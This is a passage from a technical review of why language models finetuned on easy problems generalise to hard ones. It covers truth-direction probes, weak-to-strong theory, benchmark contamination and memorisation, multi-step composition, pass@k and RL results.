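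In a run of the published ICM code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search finished. These problems weaken the evidence for ICM as a method. They weaken the elicitation explanation less, because even cruder methods got most of the gain on small training sets.

None of this tests easy-to-hard generalisation directly, because the training and test questions came from the same datasets. The models also judged answers instead of producing them.

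Kordi and colleagues found small or negative gains with instruct models, which fits the prediction that such models have less to gain. But Wen and colleagues found that chat models with no examples in the prompt did far worse on all three tasks than base models finetuned on their own labels. Developers had already finetuned those chat models on a great deal of human feedback, so general instruction tuning evidently doesn't bring out every ability. The prediction should therefore only apply to tasks that the earlier finetuning covered well.

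### An internal direction for truth

For easy examples to bring out a model's ability to solve hard problems, easy and hard problems must rely on something shared inside the model. Hase and colleagues suggest that this might be a representation of truth. If activations for true and false statements differ in the same way at every level of difficulty, examples from any level could teach the model to rely on that difference.

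Each set of activations is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A truth direction is a line through this space along which true statements lie towards one end and false ones towards the other. The probes that Canavan and colleagues used measure this by adding "Yes" and then "No" to the same claim. If φ⁺ and φ⁻ are the two sets of activations, after subtracting the average for each ending, the score is

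score = w · (φ⁺ − φ⁻)

where w is the direction that training has to find. A high score means that "Yes" looks true and "No" looks false. If w is the same for third-grade and college science, third-grade questions are enough to find it.

Researchers can even look for w without labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction along which the two versions of a claim get confident and opposite scores. But CCS is much less reliable than finetuning. In the comparison by Wen and colleagues, it reached 67% on GSM8K, 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on Alpaca, even after they picked the best layer for each task.

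Probes trained on easy statements have had more success. Canavan and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Bao, Zhang and others, *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, in which probes trained on simple declarative statements also worked on harder multiple-choice questions. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and others finetuned models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Linear probes could still recover the right answers from the activations, even on problems harder than those they were trained on.

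These results show that the activations contain a signal that carries over from easy to hard questions, but not whether ordinary finetuning uses it. Hase and colleagues offer the truth direction as a possible explanation but don't test it. It would fit best for multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to recognise the true option, and less well for GSM8K, where transfer was weaker.

### When something else stands out more than truth

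A direction that works perfectly on easy statements may respond to other things too. Suppose a prompt mentions that a professor prefers one of two answers. Let t be +1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and let a be +1 for the answer the professor prefers and −1 for the other. If the directions for truth and for the professor's opinion overlap, a probe for truth gives roughly

score = s × t + c × a

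where s is the strength of the truth signal and c is how much of the professor's opinion leaks into the score.

On an easy question with s = 1 and c = 0.5, a true answer that the professor rejects scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the probe still labels it true. On a hard question, the model is less sure and s may be only 0.3, so the same answer scores −0.2 and the probe labels it false. This error doesn't show up when training on statements that never mention a professor, because a is always zero and c has no effect.

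Canavan and colleagues ran almost this experiment with their probe trained on number comparisons. In one GSM8K test, the prompt included a claim that a professor had given a particular answer, which matched either the correct or the incorrect solution at random. This lowered most methods' scores by more than 10 points. Adding punctuation to one solution changed most scores by less than 5 points, and changing its tense changed them by less than 2. The size of the effect seems to depend on how much the distraction matters to the model, as the leakage account would predict.

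The same thing happened with online comments that could be toxic, sexually explicit or both. When the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, most methods' predictions matched toxicity at least as closely as they matched explicitness, so the prompt did not reliably determine which feature the methods predicted.

Another test mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give the solutions very high or very low scores and the opinions scores near the middle. The researchers measured the share of the total variation in scores that came from the solutions. This share would be 50% if the method treated both kinds of statement alike, and close to 100% if it gave confident scores only to the solutions. It stayed below 60% for every method without labels for the target task, including the number-comparison probe. The scores therefore do little to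 show whether a question has a correct answer.

The probe did best at telling safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones, but it could have done so partly by responding to differences in style. A weaker model had written at least one of the ten commands in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. With the smaller, 8-billion-weight model, CCS beat the number-comparison probe by 8 points when it could use unlabelled command sequences, so that model's activations contained a better signal than the number-comparison probe had picked up.

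These experiments used probes and prompts, so SFT on easy data might be more robust. The professor test is also a little unfair, since professors are usually right in ordinary text and their opinion is normally good evidence. But a person relying on easy-to-hard generalisation would have the same problem, because when a question is too hard to check, nobody can tell whether the model is giving the true answer or repeating the professor's opinion.

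Joshua Clymer and others found a related problem in 2023 with GENIES, a benchmark of cases where the test data differ from the training data in some important way. Reward models meant to judge how well a reply follows instructions tended by default to favour replies that resembled internet text. Methods based on internal activations generalised better than ordinary finetuning, but they still often failed to separate following instructions from other behaviour that accompanied it in training.

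### Pretraining as a good starting point

Two theoretical papers from May 2026 try to explain how pretraining lets a strong model learn from a weaker one whose labels are partly wrong. Both replace the language model with something much simpler and treat learning a task as finding a direction.

In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume that the correct label for an input x is f(v · x), where v is an unknown direction and f is a known curve. The student has its own direction w, which training must turn towards v. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to v. With 10,000 dimensions, the typical angle is about 89.4 degrees.

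The researchers choose a task with no simple linear or quadratic trend, so the examples give a student that starts at random almost no indication of which direction to move in. Even with correct labels, this student learns essentially nothing if the number of examples is only proportional to the number of dimensions.

In the theory, pretraining is a way to choose a better starting point for the student. The inputs vary most in one direction, which a standard statistical method can find without labels. If that direction is close enough to v, the student starts in a region where training on the examples moves it towards the right answer. The proof guarantees this only within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of v, depending on f, but in simulations the region extended to about 50 degrees.

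The expected squared distance between w and v then has an upper limit that moves towards

7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²

Here δ sets the size of each update, G is the noise from individual examples, μ is the strength of the pull towards v, and φ is the bias from the supervisor's mistakes. If the labels are correct, φ is zero and the second term disappears. Otherwise, training the student on more examples does not remove it.

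This limit alone doesn't guarantee that the student ends up better than its supervisor. The theory represents the supervisor as a direction too, so the student could fit all of the supervisor's labels perfectly by copying that direction. In the simulations, a student with a good start quickly overtook the supervisor but slowly fell back towards the supervisor's level when training went on too long.

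Yao and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to judge which replies were more helpful or harmless. The classifiers used activations from 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, and were trained on labels from models with 1 billion weights. On the helpfulness data, classifiers from roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints did not outperform the model that supplied their labels. Classifiers from later checkpoints did, and their scores then levelled off with some fluctuation. This is good evidence that pretraining matters for learning from a weaker model, but the test did not separate easy questions from hard ones.

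### Knowing roughly where to look

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, assume that pretraining has given the strong model a small set of dimensions that contains the right direction for each task. This is less specific than a nearly correct direction, because the model still has to learn which direction within that set is right.

Restricting the search greatly reduces the data needed. In their simulation, the full space has 1,024 dimensions and the relevant part has 128. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, the strong model should in theory need about 1,400 (128^1.5) examples, compared with about 130 million for ordinary SFT. In the simulation, many of the strong model's units were closely aligned with the right direction after 10,000 steps of learning from the weaker model. With SFT, they still weren't closely aligned after 20 million steps, and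 units that had served a related task had begun to shift towards the new one.

The student that learns from the weaker model has an advantage over SFT in this comparison because of two differences in training, not because flawed labels are better than correct ones. First, the student's inputs come almost entirely from the relevant 128 dimensions, because the theory assumes that the student generates them itself, while the SFT inputs are spread over all 1,024. Second, the student trains on a transformed version of the labels, while SFT uses correct labels with some random noise.

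The weak model is also fairly good at its own task. The proof requires its error to shrink as the number of relevant dimensions grows, and the strong model's guaranteed accuracy on the task is no better than the weak model's. The strong model ends up more capable overall because it learns the task while keeping other abilities that the weak model never had.

### Flawed labels and easy questions

Neither theory distinguishes between easy and hard questions, so neither predicts how far training on easy ones will generalise to hard ones. Both assume a student model trained on typical inputs with some wrong labels, whereas a model finetuned on third-grade science is trained on atypical inputs with correct labels.

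In the setting that Yao and colleagues use, a student that has found the right rule, v, will disagree with its supervisor's wrong labels, and further training will push it away from v. Correct labels on easy questions don't cause this problem, because the right rule fits all of them, but other rules may fit them equally well. For example, "choose the true answer" and "choose the answer an expert would endorse" agree on almost every third-grade question, so finetuning on those questions can't separate them. Which rule the model follows on a hard question, where the expert may be wrong, depends on which one pretraining has made easier to find.

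## Had the model already seen the hard material in pretraining?

A model finetuned on third-grade questions may still have been trained on plenty of college material, because its pretraining text probably included textbooks, exam papers and forum posts in which people work through college problems. According to the leakage explanation, the model does well on the college test because its training as a whole already covered everything in the test.

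The leakage and elicitation explanations can both be true, because finetuning could bring out what the model got from hard material in pretraining. The important question is whether the model learned an ability from that material or only memorised answers.

### Three degrees of leakage

The hard material in a pretraining corpus could be:

1. the test questions themselves, perhaps with their answers
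2. other questions of the same difficulty, with solutions
3. general text that teaches the method, such as a textbook chapter on reaction rates.

If the corpus contains the test questions, the model may score well only because it remembers the answers. Its score would then not show how well it would do on new college questions, which would undermine the whole finding.

Textbook chapters are different because developers include them in pretraining for models to learn from. This is no more cheating than a student reading a textbook.

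Solved questions of the same difficulty fall in between. The model still has to apply what it learned to a new question, but it has already seen the hard training data that the experiment was supposed to withhold. This matters little for getting good answers to college questions, but it matters a lot for training models on tasks that no person can do, because no corpus contains human solutions to those tasks.

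### How memorised questions inflate SGR

Suppose the pretraining text contained 30% of the hard test questions. Before finetuning, the model answers 60% of these correctly, because it doesn't always respond to the prompt with the answer it remembers. A few examples of any difficulty fix that and raise the score to 90%. On the unseen questions, hard training data is twice as useful as easy data:

| Test questions | Before finetuning | After easy data | After hard data | SGR |
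|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen (70%) | 30% | 36% | 42% | 50% |
| Memorised (30%) | 60% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Whole test | 39.0% | 52.2% | 56.4% | 76% |

The researchers see only the bottom row, where SGR is 13.2/17.4, or about 76%. The memorised questions make up less than a third of the test but account for 9 of the 17.4 points gained from hard data, so they strongly affect the ratio.

Even a little memorisation can produce a high SGR. If only 10% of the test was memorised, and neither kind of training helped with the unseen questions, the three scores would be 33%, 36% and 36%, and SGR would be 100%.

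However, memorised questions don't affect SGR if the model already recalls the answers before finetuning. If the model scored 90% on them both before and after finetuning, they would add the same 27 points to each overall test score, and SGR would stay at 50%. Memorisation therefore inflates SGR only when finetuning improves recall, which is probably more likely with a base model that doesn't yet respond well to questions.

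### Could the original studies rule this out?

Hase and colleagues could not check whether the models' training data included test questions from any of their four datasets. They concede that the models may have repeated memorised answers to hard questions, and recommend that future studies use private test sets or questions collected after pretraining.

Kordi and colleagues make a similar concession, but argue that comparing difficulty bands within a dataset reduces the problem. That is true if leaked questions are spread evenly across the bands. They may not be, because if many models have memorised a question, few will get it wrong, and it will end up in an easy band. The hardest bands may then contain fewer leaked questions than the college questions that Hase and colleagues used. This could be another reason why Kordi and colleagues found less transfer.

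### Signs of memorised test questions

One way to look for memorisation is to cut a test question short and see whether the model can supply the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, did this with MATH500 and other sets of mathematics problems. Given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B continued with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?", which includes a number it could hardly have guessed, and then gave the correct answer, 7.

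These are the results when the models saw the first 60% of each problem:

| Model and test | Rest of the problem reproduced exactly | Correct answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The exact reproductions are strong evidence that Qwen's training data contained many of the MATH500 problems. The Qwen3 base models showed the same pattern, and the 14-billion-weight version reproduced 43.6% of the endings.

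The models' answers to the shortened problems are weaker evidence. The Llama base model got only 1.6% of the MATH500 problems right in this setup even when they were complete, so its low score on the shortened ones is little evidence about memorisation. The LiveMathBench problems are also harder, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved only 7% of them when given the full text.

The problem affects several studies described earlier. Siyuan Liu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and MATH500 in their main grid, although their experiments with generated iGSM problems avoid the problem. Kordi and colleagues finetuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on problems from MATH, the collection that MATH500 comes from. Wu and colleagues found that these two models answered 31.2% and 15.0% of the shortened MATH500 problems correctly. Some of those answers may be lucky guesses, but probably not all.

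Wu and colleagues also found that training can raise a score without information about which answers are right. RL with random rewards noticeably improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, but did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse. The prompt format partly explains this. The Qwen model scored 72.2% when given only the problem and 50.6% when the prompt used the official chat template, so training with the template could gain about 20 points just by getting the model used to it.

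Wu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining improvement to recall, because random rewards gave no reliable gain on newly generated arithmetic problems. This comparison doesn't isolate memorisation, since those problems have long decimal answers and are quite unlike competition mathematics. But a gain like this would push SGR towards 100% whether it comes from format or recall.

### Similar questions with solutions

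Developers sometimes put hard practice problems into a model's training data on purpose. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that the training mix for OLMo 2, an open model from Ai2, included the GSM8K training problems. If someone finetuned OLMo 2 on only the two- and three-step problems, the model would already have trained on the eight-step ones.

Other overlaps are accidental and hard to find. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's training data for "semantic duplicates" of test questions. A semantic duplicate is worded differently from the test question, but a model that learns to solve it can also solve the test question. For example, one programming test asks for a function that turns a nested list into a flat one, and the training data contained a differently written function that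 does the same job.

The search covered all of the data used after pretraining and a 1% sample of the pretraining data. It found semantic duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and for 76% of a set of competition problems from the website CodeForces. The filters that developers normally use mainly detect matching text, and none of those tested removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. Olmo 3's RL data also contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the logic puzzles in the ZebraLogic test set. The Olmo team has since fixed this.

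Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether semantic duplicates help a model with other questions from the same test, as well as the ones they duplicate. They finetuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half of the 250 MuSR puzzles they used, and accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves. It stayed near chance on a different set of detective puzzles, but that set may have been too hard to show an improvement.

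In a more realistic test, they then mixed four rewritten versions of each of 125 puzzles into a finetuning set of 10,000 examples, to match their estimate of how often duplicates of a given question occur naturally. After ten passes, accuracy on the other 125 puzzles was 9.9 points higher for Qwen3-8B than after training on clean data, and 11.4 points higher for both Qwen3.5-9B and Olmo 3. Part of the Olmo 3 difference arose because the accuracy of the model trained on clean data fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes.

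Solved questions of the same kind can therefore improve performance on questions the model has never seen. But versions of a single test made up 5% of the finetuning data, and a few such questions scattered through trillions of tokens of pretraining text could have a much smaller effect.

Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates than harder ones. If that is generally true, leakage should help least with the hardest questions. This would fit the finding that transfer fades as the difficulty gap grows, but so would several other explanations.

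### Does the model recall answers or use methods?

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the pretraining documents that most affected a model's answers. The exact way to measure a document's effect is to remove it and train the model again, which is far too expensive. They used an approximation called an influence function:

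influence of x = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(x)

L(x) is the model's loss on document x, and f is the log probability of the answer. The gradient, ∇, is how a quantity changes as the weights change. H describes the curvature of the training loss, and −H⁻¹∇L(x) estimates how the trained weights would shift if x counted for slightly more in training. The influence is positive if that shift makes the answer more likely.

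They calculated this for two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, using 5 million pretraining documents. They used 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions for each model. The reasoning questions involved doing two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving simple equations.

For the factual questions, the answer appeared in at least one of the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% of the time with the larger one. For the reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. Ruis and colleagues did find answers to reasoning steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in documents outside the top 500, so the answers weren't simply missing from the documents.

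The documents that influenced reasoning tended to demonstrate a method. For the larger model, documents showing how to calculate a slope, in code or as a formula, were among the top 100 for all 20 slope questions. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the numbers differed. This mostly didn't happen with control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning.

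This is good evidence that models can learn a method from general text and apply it to new numbers. But the documents were a small sample of the pretraining data, so the most influential ones may have been left out. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the results, because the documents they found were clearly relevant and it would be odd for a model to depend on rare documents for such simple arithmetic. A more important limitation is that they chose tasks on which the models were at least 80% accurate, and recall may play a larger part in college-level problems.

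*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) adds some support of a different kind. Its models train first on abstract data generated by simple algorithms, then on ordinary language, code or mathematics. Adding 0.1% to 0.3% more tokens of abstract data consistently improved the results. This data can't contain the answers to exam questions, so the benefit must come from more general skills.

Facts are different, because a model can't work out most of them by applying a method. Ye and colleagues tested OLMo 2 with multiple-choice questions about facts in its training data and about events after its release. The 32-billion-parameter version got 80% to 83% of the first kind right, but only about 44% of the second. Including five examples in the prompt didn't help with either kind. The gap is probably exaggerated, because the researchers removed every question about recent events that any of three OLMo 2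 models had answered correctly without seeing the options. Still, college chemistry requires facts as well as methods, so a model finetuned on third-grade questions can't do well at it unless its pretraining data included some of the hard material.

### Can a model generalise without having seen the task?

Burns and colleagues list pretraining leakage as one of the main differences between their experiments and the problem they care about. GPT-4's pretraining data very likely included simple science questions like those in one of their tests, and many other examples of people doing such tasks well. A future model with superhuman abilities would have no such examples to learn from, so its abilities might be harder to bring out. Burns and colleagues suspect that leakage makes examples in the prompt look more effective than finetuning. If so, leakage could affect the main results of Hase and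 colleagues, which come from prompting, although SGR was also mostly high with QLoRA finetuning.

To avoid the problem, Burns and colleagues ran an experiment with images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier, which labelled 40,000 photographs from a collection called ImageNet. The students were linear probes on two networks pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without any labels. The table shows accuracy on another 10,000 photographs, where AlexNet itself scored 56.6%:

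| Pretrained network | Probe trained on AlexNet's labels | Probe trained on correct labels | Performance gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students beat their supervisor, although their pretraining included no labels for them to remember. Pretraining can therefore help a model go beyond its supervision even when the pretraining data included no examples of the task. But the students learned from partly wrong labels on photographs of all kinds, not from correct labels on easy ones, so this is only indirect evidence about easy-to-hard generalisation. The better student also recovered a smaller share of the gap, so it is unclear how well this would work with much stronger models.

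### Questions written after the model was trained

A model can't have memorised a question that didn't exist when its training data was collected. The AIME has new problems every year, so comparing results across years can help detect memorisation. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) reports that all the models it tested did substantially worse on the 2025 contest than on earlier ones. The 2025 problems may have been harder, but memorisation probably contributed to the gap for some models. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest exactly for 20% of the 2024 problems and none of the 2025 ones.

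Not every test shows such a drop. *ReasoningWeekly* (2025) compares accuracy on weekly verbal puzzles published before and after December 2024, and finds no statistically significant difference (p = 0.129). This suggests that leakage is a bigger problem for some tests than for others, though it doesn't rule out a difference on these puzzles.

Finetuning can still improve performance on new questions. In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025), versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct finetuned on small, carefully chosen datasets did better on the 2025 AIME than the original model. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) trains models on 339 problems without the correct answers and tests them on 29 problems from the 2026 AIME. The majority-vote results moved in the same direction as on older tests, so memorised test questions can't fully explain those results.

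Neither study finetunes only on easy problems, however, so neither shows how much of the gain from hard data a model could get from easy data when tested on new questions. Testing on new questions also rules out only memorisation of the test items. Solutions to decades of AIME problems are online, and a model trained on them has seen plenty of material as hard as this year's contest. To rule out this earlier exposure to hard material, researchers have to control everything the model has seen, which in practice means pretraining it on generated problems.

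## Can models combine simple skills into harder solutions, and how far?

A fifteen-step word problem may need only the skills that a three-step one needs. According to the composition explanation, many hard problems are longer or unfamiliar combinations of steps that the model learned during pretraining. Finetuning on easy problems would then help with hard ones by making the model better at the individual steps or at joining them.

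This explanation doesn't require the model to have seen problems as hard as the test or to have had a hidden ability to solve them. But it applies only to methods, because combining familiar steps can't supply a missing fact.

### Small gains on each step add up

Suppose a problem has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability r, and one mistake ruins the answer. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the model solves the problem with probability rⁿ. The table shows what happens when finetuning on easy problems raises r from 95% to 98%:

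| Steps in the problem | Solved at 95% per step | Solved at 98% per step | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 98% | 3 |
| 5 | 77% | 90% | 13 |
| 20 | 36% | 67% | 31 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 13% | 13 |

The model has learned no new skill, yet its accuracy rises ten times as much on twenty-step problems as on single steps. If training on hard problems raised r to 98.5%, the model would solve 74% of the twenty-step problems, and training on easy problems would have a high SGR of 81%.

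The gain is largest at about 30 steps and then shrinks, because even a model with 98% reliability per step fails most very long problems. The same improvement could therefore look like strong transfer in a study with moderately hard questions and weak transfer in one with very hard questions.

### When the steps are not independent

Mistakes often have a common cause. Suppose a model gets 95% of steps right because it handles 19 out of 20 kinds of problem perfectly and gets every step of the twentieth kind wrong. It then solves 95% of problems, however long they are, and more practice on the other 19 kinds won't help.

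Steps can also be harder in long problems, because the model has more to keep track of and more possible next steps to choose from. Accuracy then falls faster than the formula predicts. If the model checks its work and corrects some of its mistakes, accuracy falls more slowly.

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, prove a limit that doesn't assume independence. For a problem with T steps,

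final loss ≤ (Bk / ln 2) × (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)

Rᵢ is the model's average loss at step i when all earlier steps are correct, k is the number of tokens in each step, and B is the largest loss the theory allows on one token. The proof uses the fact that a final answer can be wrong only if some step was the first to go wrong, so the chance of a wrong answer is at most the sum of the error rates at each step. With twenty steps and a 2% error rate at each, that chance is at most 40%, compared with 33% if the steps are independent.

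The theory also bounds the extra error caused by limited data. If the model trains on n examples of each of T steps, this error grows no faster than √(T/n), so twice as many steps would need twice as many examples of each to keep the same guarantee. But this bound also grows with the number of weights in the model, so it is probably far too loose to predict the accuracy of a model with billions of weights trained on a few thousand examples.

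### From single steps to long chains

Liang and colleagues tested the idea by finetuning Qwen3-4B to apply a list of operations to a short sequence of symbols. The five operations included reversing the sequence, rotating it and removing duplicates. Each of the training sets in the table contained about 5,000 steps in total, divided into examples of different lengths. These are the percentages of test problems that the model solved when it wrote out every step:

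| Training examples | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| Three steps | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| Three and five steps | 100.0 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 90.4 |

The model could solve problems three times as long as its training examples, but only if those examples had several steps. When it gave only the final answer, it solved fewer than 6% of nine-step problems after any of the three kinds of training.

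These results also show that the independence assumption can fail badly. After one-step training, the model solved 91.8% of three-step problems, which corresponds to about 97% accuracy per step. At that rate, it should have solved 77% of nine-step problems, but it solved only 22%, which corresponds to 85% per step. A likely reason is that the model copies out the list of remaining operations as it works, and one-step examples never contain a long list, so it had to perform familiar operations within unfamiliar text.

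Keeping that record still helped on longer problems. In a related experiment, the researchers removed the remaining operations and the current input from the written steps. Average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85% to 68%, while accuracy on three-step problems hardly changed.

In another test, one operation appeared only in single-step examples, while the others also appeared in longer ones. The model still solved 67% to 87% of nine-step problems, depending on which operation was limited this way. By contrast, the network that Lake and Baroni trained from scratch learned "jump" in isolation and then failed on nearly all new combinations with it. Pretraining and writing out the steps may each explain part of the difference.

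Models can also learn individual skills from problems that combine them. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) trained models only on problems that apply three functions in a row, then tested them on single functions and on chains of up to eight. Adding RL after SFT gave a 43.7% gain on single functions. RL also helped much more with new combinations than with ones from the training data.

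### What pass@k measures

In these experiments, higher accuracy could mean either that the model gained a new ability or that it became more reliable at something it could already do. Researchers try to separate the two with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts (pass@128) is about 92%. A model that nearly always fails on a single try may therefore still be able to solve the problem.

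If finetuning raises pass@1 but not pass@128, it has probably made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. If pass@128 rises as well, the model can now solve problems that it previously failed to solve in 128 attempts.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives an example of the first case. The researchers took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RL and right afterwards. In those first answers, the model always chose the most likely next token. When they let the original model make varied attempts, it solved the problems 23.5% of the time on average, and each one at least once in 64 attempts. RL made the correct solutions more likely, but the model could already produce them.

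One weakness of pass@k is that it counts lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 128 random guesses would include the right answer about 12% of the time. On multiple-choice questions with four options, 16 random guesses would include it 99% of the time, which makes pass@k useless for tests such as ARC and MMLU.

A low score also doesn't prove the model can't solve a problem. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@128 is only 1.3%. So in these studies, a "new ability" means the model can solve a problem within a practical number of attempts, when it couldn't before.

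### Training just beyond the pretraining range

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues controlled all of the model's training data. They counted a solution as correct only if every step and the final answer were right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

Researchers pretrained a model with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems about zoos, schools and film festivals. In one problem, a city has 22 schools of three kinds. Several steps of arithmetic show that 16 of them are medical schools. The other six include two more elementary schools than high schools, so there are four elementary schools and two high schools.

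The pretraining problems had 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then trained copies of the model with GRPO on about 200,000 problems each, drawn from one of four ranges of difficulty. The table describes how each copy did on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the original model almost never solved even in 128 attempts:

| Operations in the RL problems | Reward during RL | Effect on problems with 15–20 operations |
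|---|---|---|
| 7–10 | Levelled off | Little or no gain |
| 9–12 | Rose | Some improvement |
| 11–14 | Rose | Pass@128 of about 23% |
| 17–20 | Levelled off | Little or no gain |

The result for 11 to 14 operations is a real case of easy-to-hard generalisation, because the model had not trained on anything longer than 14 operations at any stage. The effect is modest, though, as only 5.6% of single attempts succeeded (pass@1). That figure is an average, and the success rate probably differs a lot between problems with 15 operations and problems with 20.

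Problems with 17 to 20 operations were too hard for the model to learn from, since GRPO needs some correct attempts. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) explains why correct attempts become so rare on long problems. If a model is competent only over short blocks of reasoning, its chance of solving a long problem shrinks exponentially with the number of blocks. With a 30% chance per block, it would solve about one in 400 problems with five blocks and one in 170,000 with ten.

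On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128, whichever range of problems it used. Zhang and colleagues conclude that on problems pretraining has covered, RL only sharpens existing abilities. This is plausible, but the original model's pass@128 was already close to 100%, so the test could hardly have shown otherwise.

Rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers helped further. In RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, basing 80% of the reward on the steps raised pass@1 on the hardest problems from 5.6% to 9.9%, and pass@128 from 23.2% to 27.7%. A model rewarded only for final answers can learn faulty steps that happen to work on shorter problems.

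### What pretraining has to supply

Zhang and colleagues also varied the pretraining data. In one experiment, they pretrained the model on problems of every length in one context but only two-operation problems in a second, then used RL to train it on all lengths in both. When the second context made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model did not learn to solve problems in that context during RL. When it made up 1%, the model learned to solve them, even those with 20 operations.

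This supports the composition explanation because the model combined simple steps from one context with longer reasoning patterns from another. But 1% of the pretraining data is still 100 million tokens, far more than most finetuning sets. The model also practised long problems in the second context during RL, so its success didn't come from easy examples alone.

The model also needed a fair amount of that practice. In a version with 1% exposure during pretraining, it showed little transfer when the second context made up 1% or less of the RL problems. When that share was about 10%, its pass@128 in the second context rose by more than 76 points.

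Much less exposure was needed when pretraining included long problems in both contexts. Exposure of 0.1% was enough for substantial transfer, even with no problems from the second context during RL. A few harder examples during pretraining may therefore help more than many easy ones.

Another experiment varied the share of pretraining problems near the top of the 2-to-10-operation range. Models that saw more of them did better before and after RL. But RL added most when these problems made up about 20% of the data, raising pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. The gain was smaller at lower shares because pretraining had not taught the model enough for RL to build on, and at higher shares because the model had less room to improve.

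Developers can also add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and finetuning. The model still learns to predict text, but from a narrower set of more relevant data. Zhang and colleagues mid-trained a model mostly on worked solutions to problems with 11 to 14 operations, then ran RL on problems in the same range. They compared ways of dividing a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and RL.

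Pass@1 was highest with 80% of the compute on mid-training for problems with 11 to 14 operations, and with 80% on RL for problems with 15 to 20. Mid-training on worked solutions seems to teach a given level of difficulty efficiently, while RL does more to extend the model beyond it. The best split for pass@128 on the hardest problems depended on the compute budget, and RL alone often did best with larger budgets.

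The comparison equalises compute but not supervision. Mid-training needs a full solution to every problem, whereas RL needs only the answer.

Mid-training can make a large difference to real models too. IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI’s reasoning power* reports that mid-training raised Granite-3.3-8B's accuracy on MATH500 from 16.9% to 75.5%, and RL then raised it to 79.5%. The average answer grew from 120 tokens to 2,254, so much of the gain may have come from writing out the steps. Without pass@k for the original model, it is hard to tell how much of the ability was new.

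### Does RL add abilities to real models?

In 2025, Yang Yue and others compared models before and after RL on mathematics and programming. The RL-trained models did better with a single attempt, but their lead shrank as the number of attempts grew, and in some cases the original models overtook them. The researchers concluded that RL-trained models stay within the limits of the base model.

RL can lower pass@k by concentrating on solutions that work most often. Suppose a model solves every problem in a set 5% of the time. RL raises its success rate to 90% on 60% of the problems but lowers it to zero on the other 40%. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 54%, while pass@128 falls from 99.9% to 60%.

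Lifan Yuan and others reached the opposite conclusion the same year. They used artificial functions so they could control which combinations a model practised. After RL, their model could apply functions in new combinations that the original model couldn't handle.

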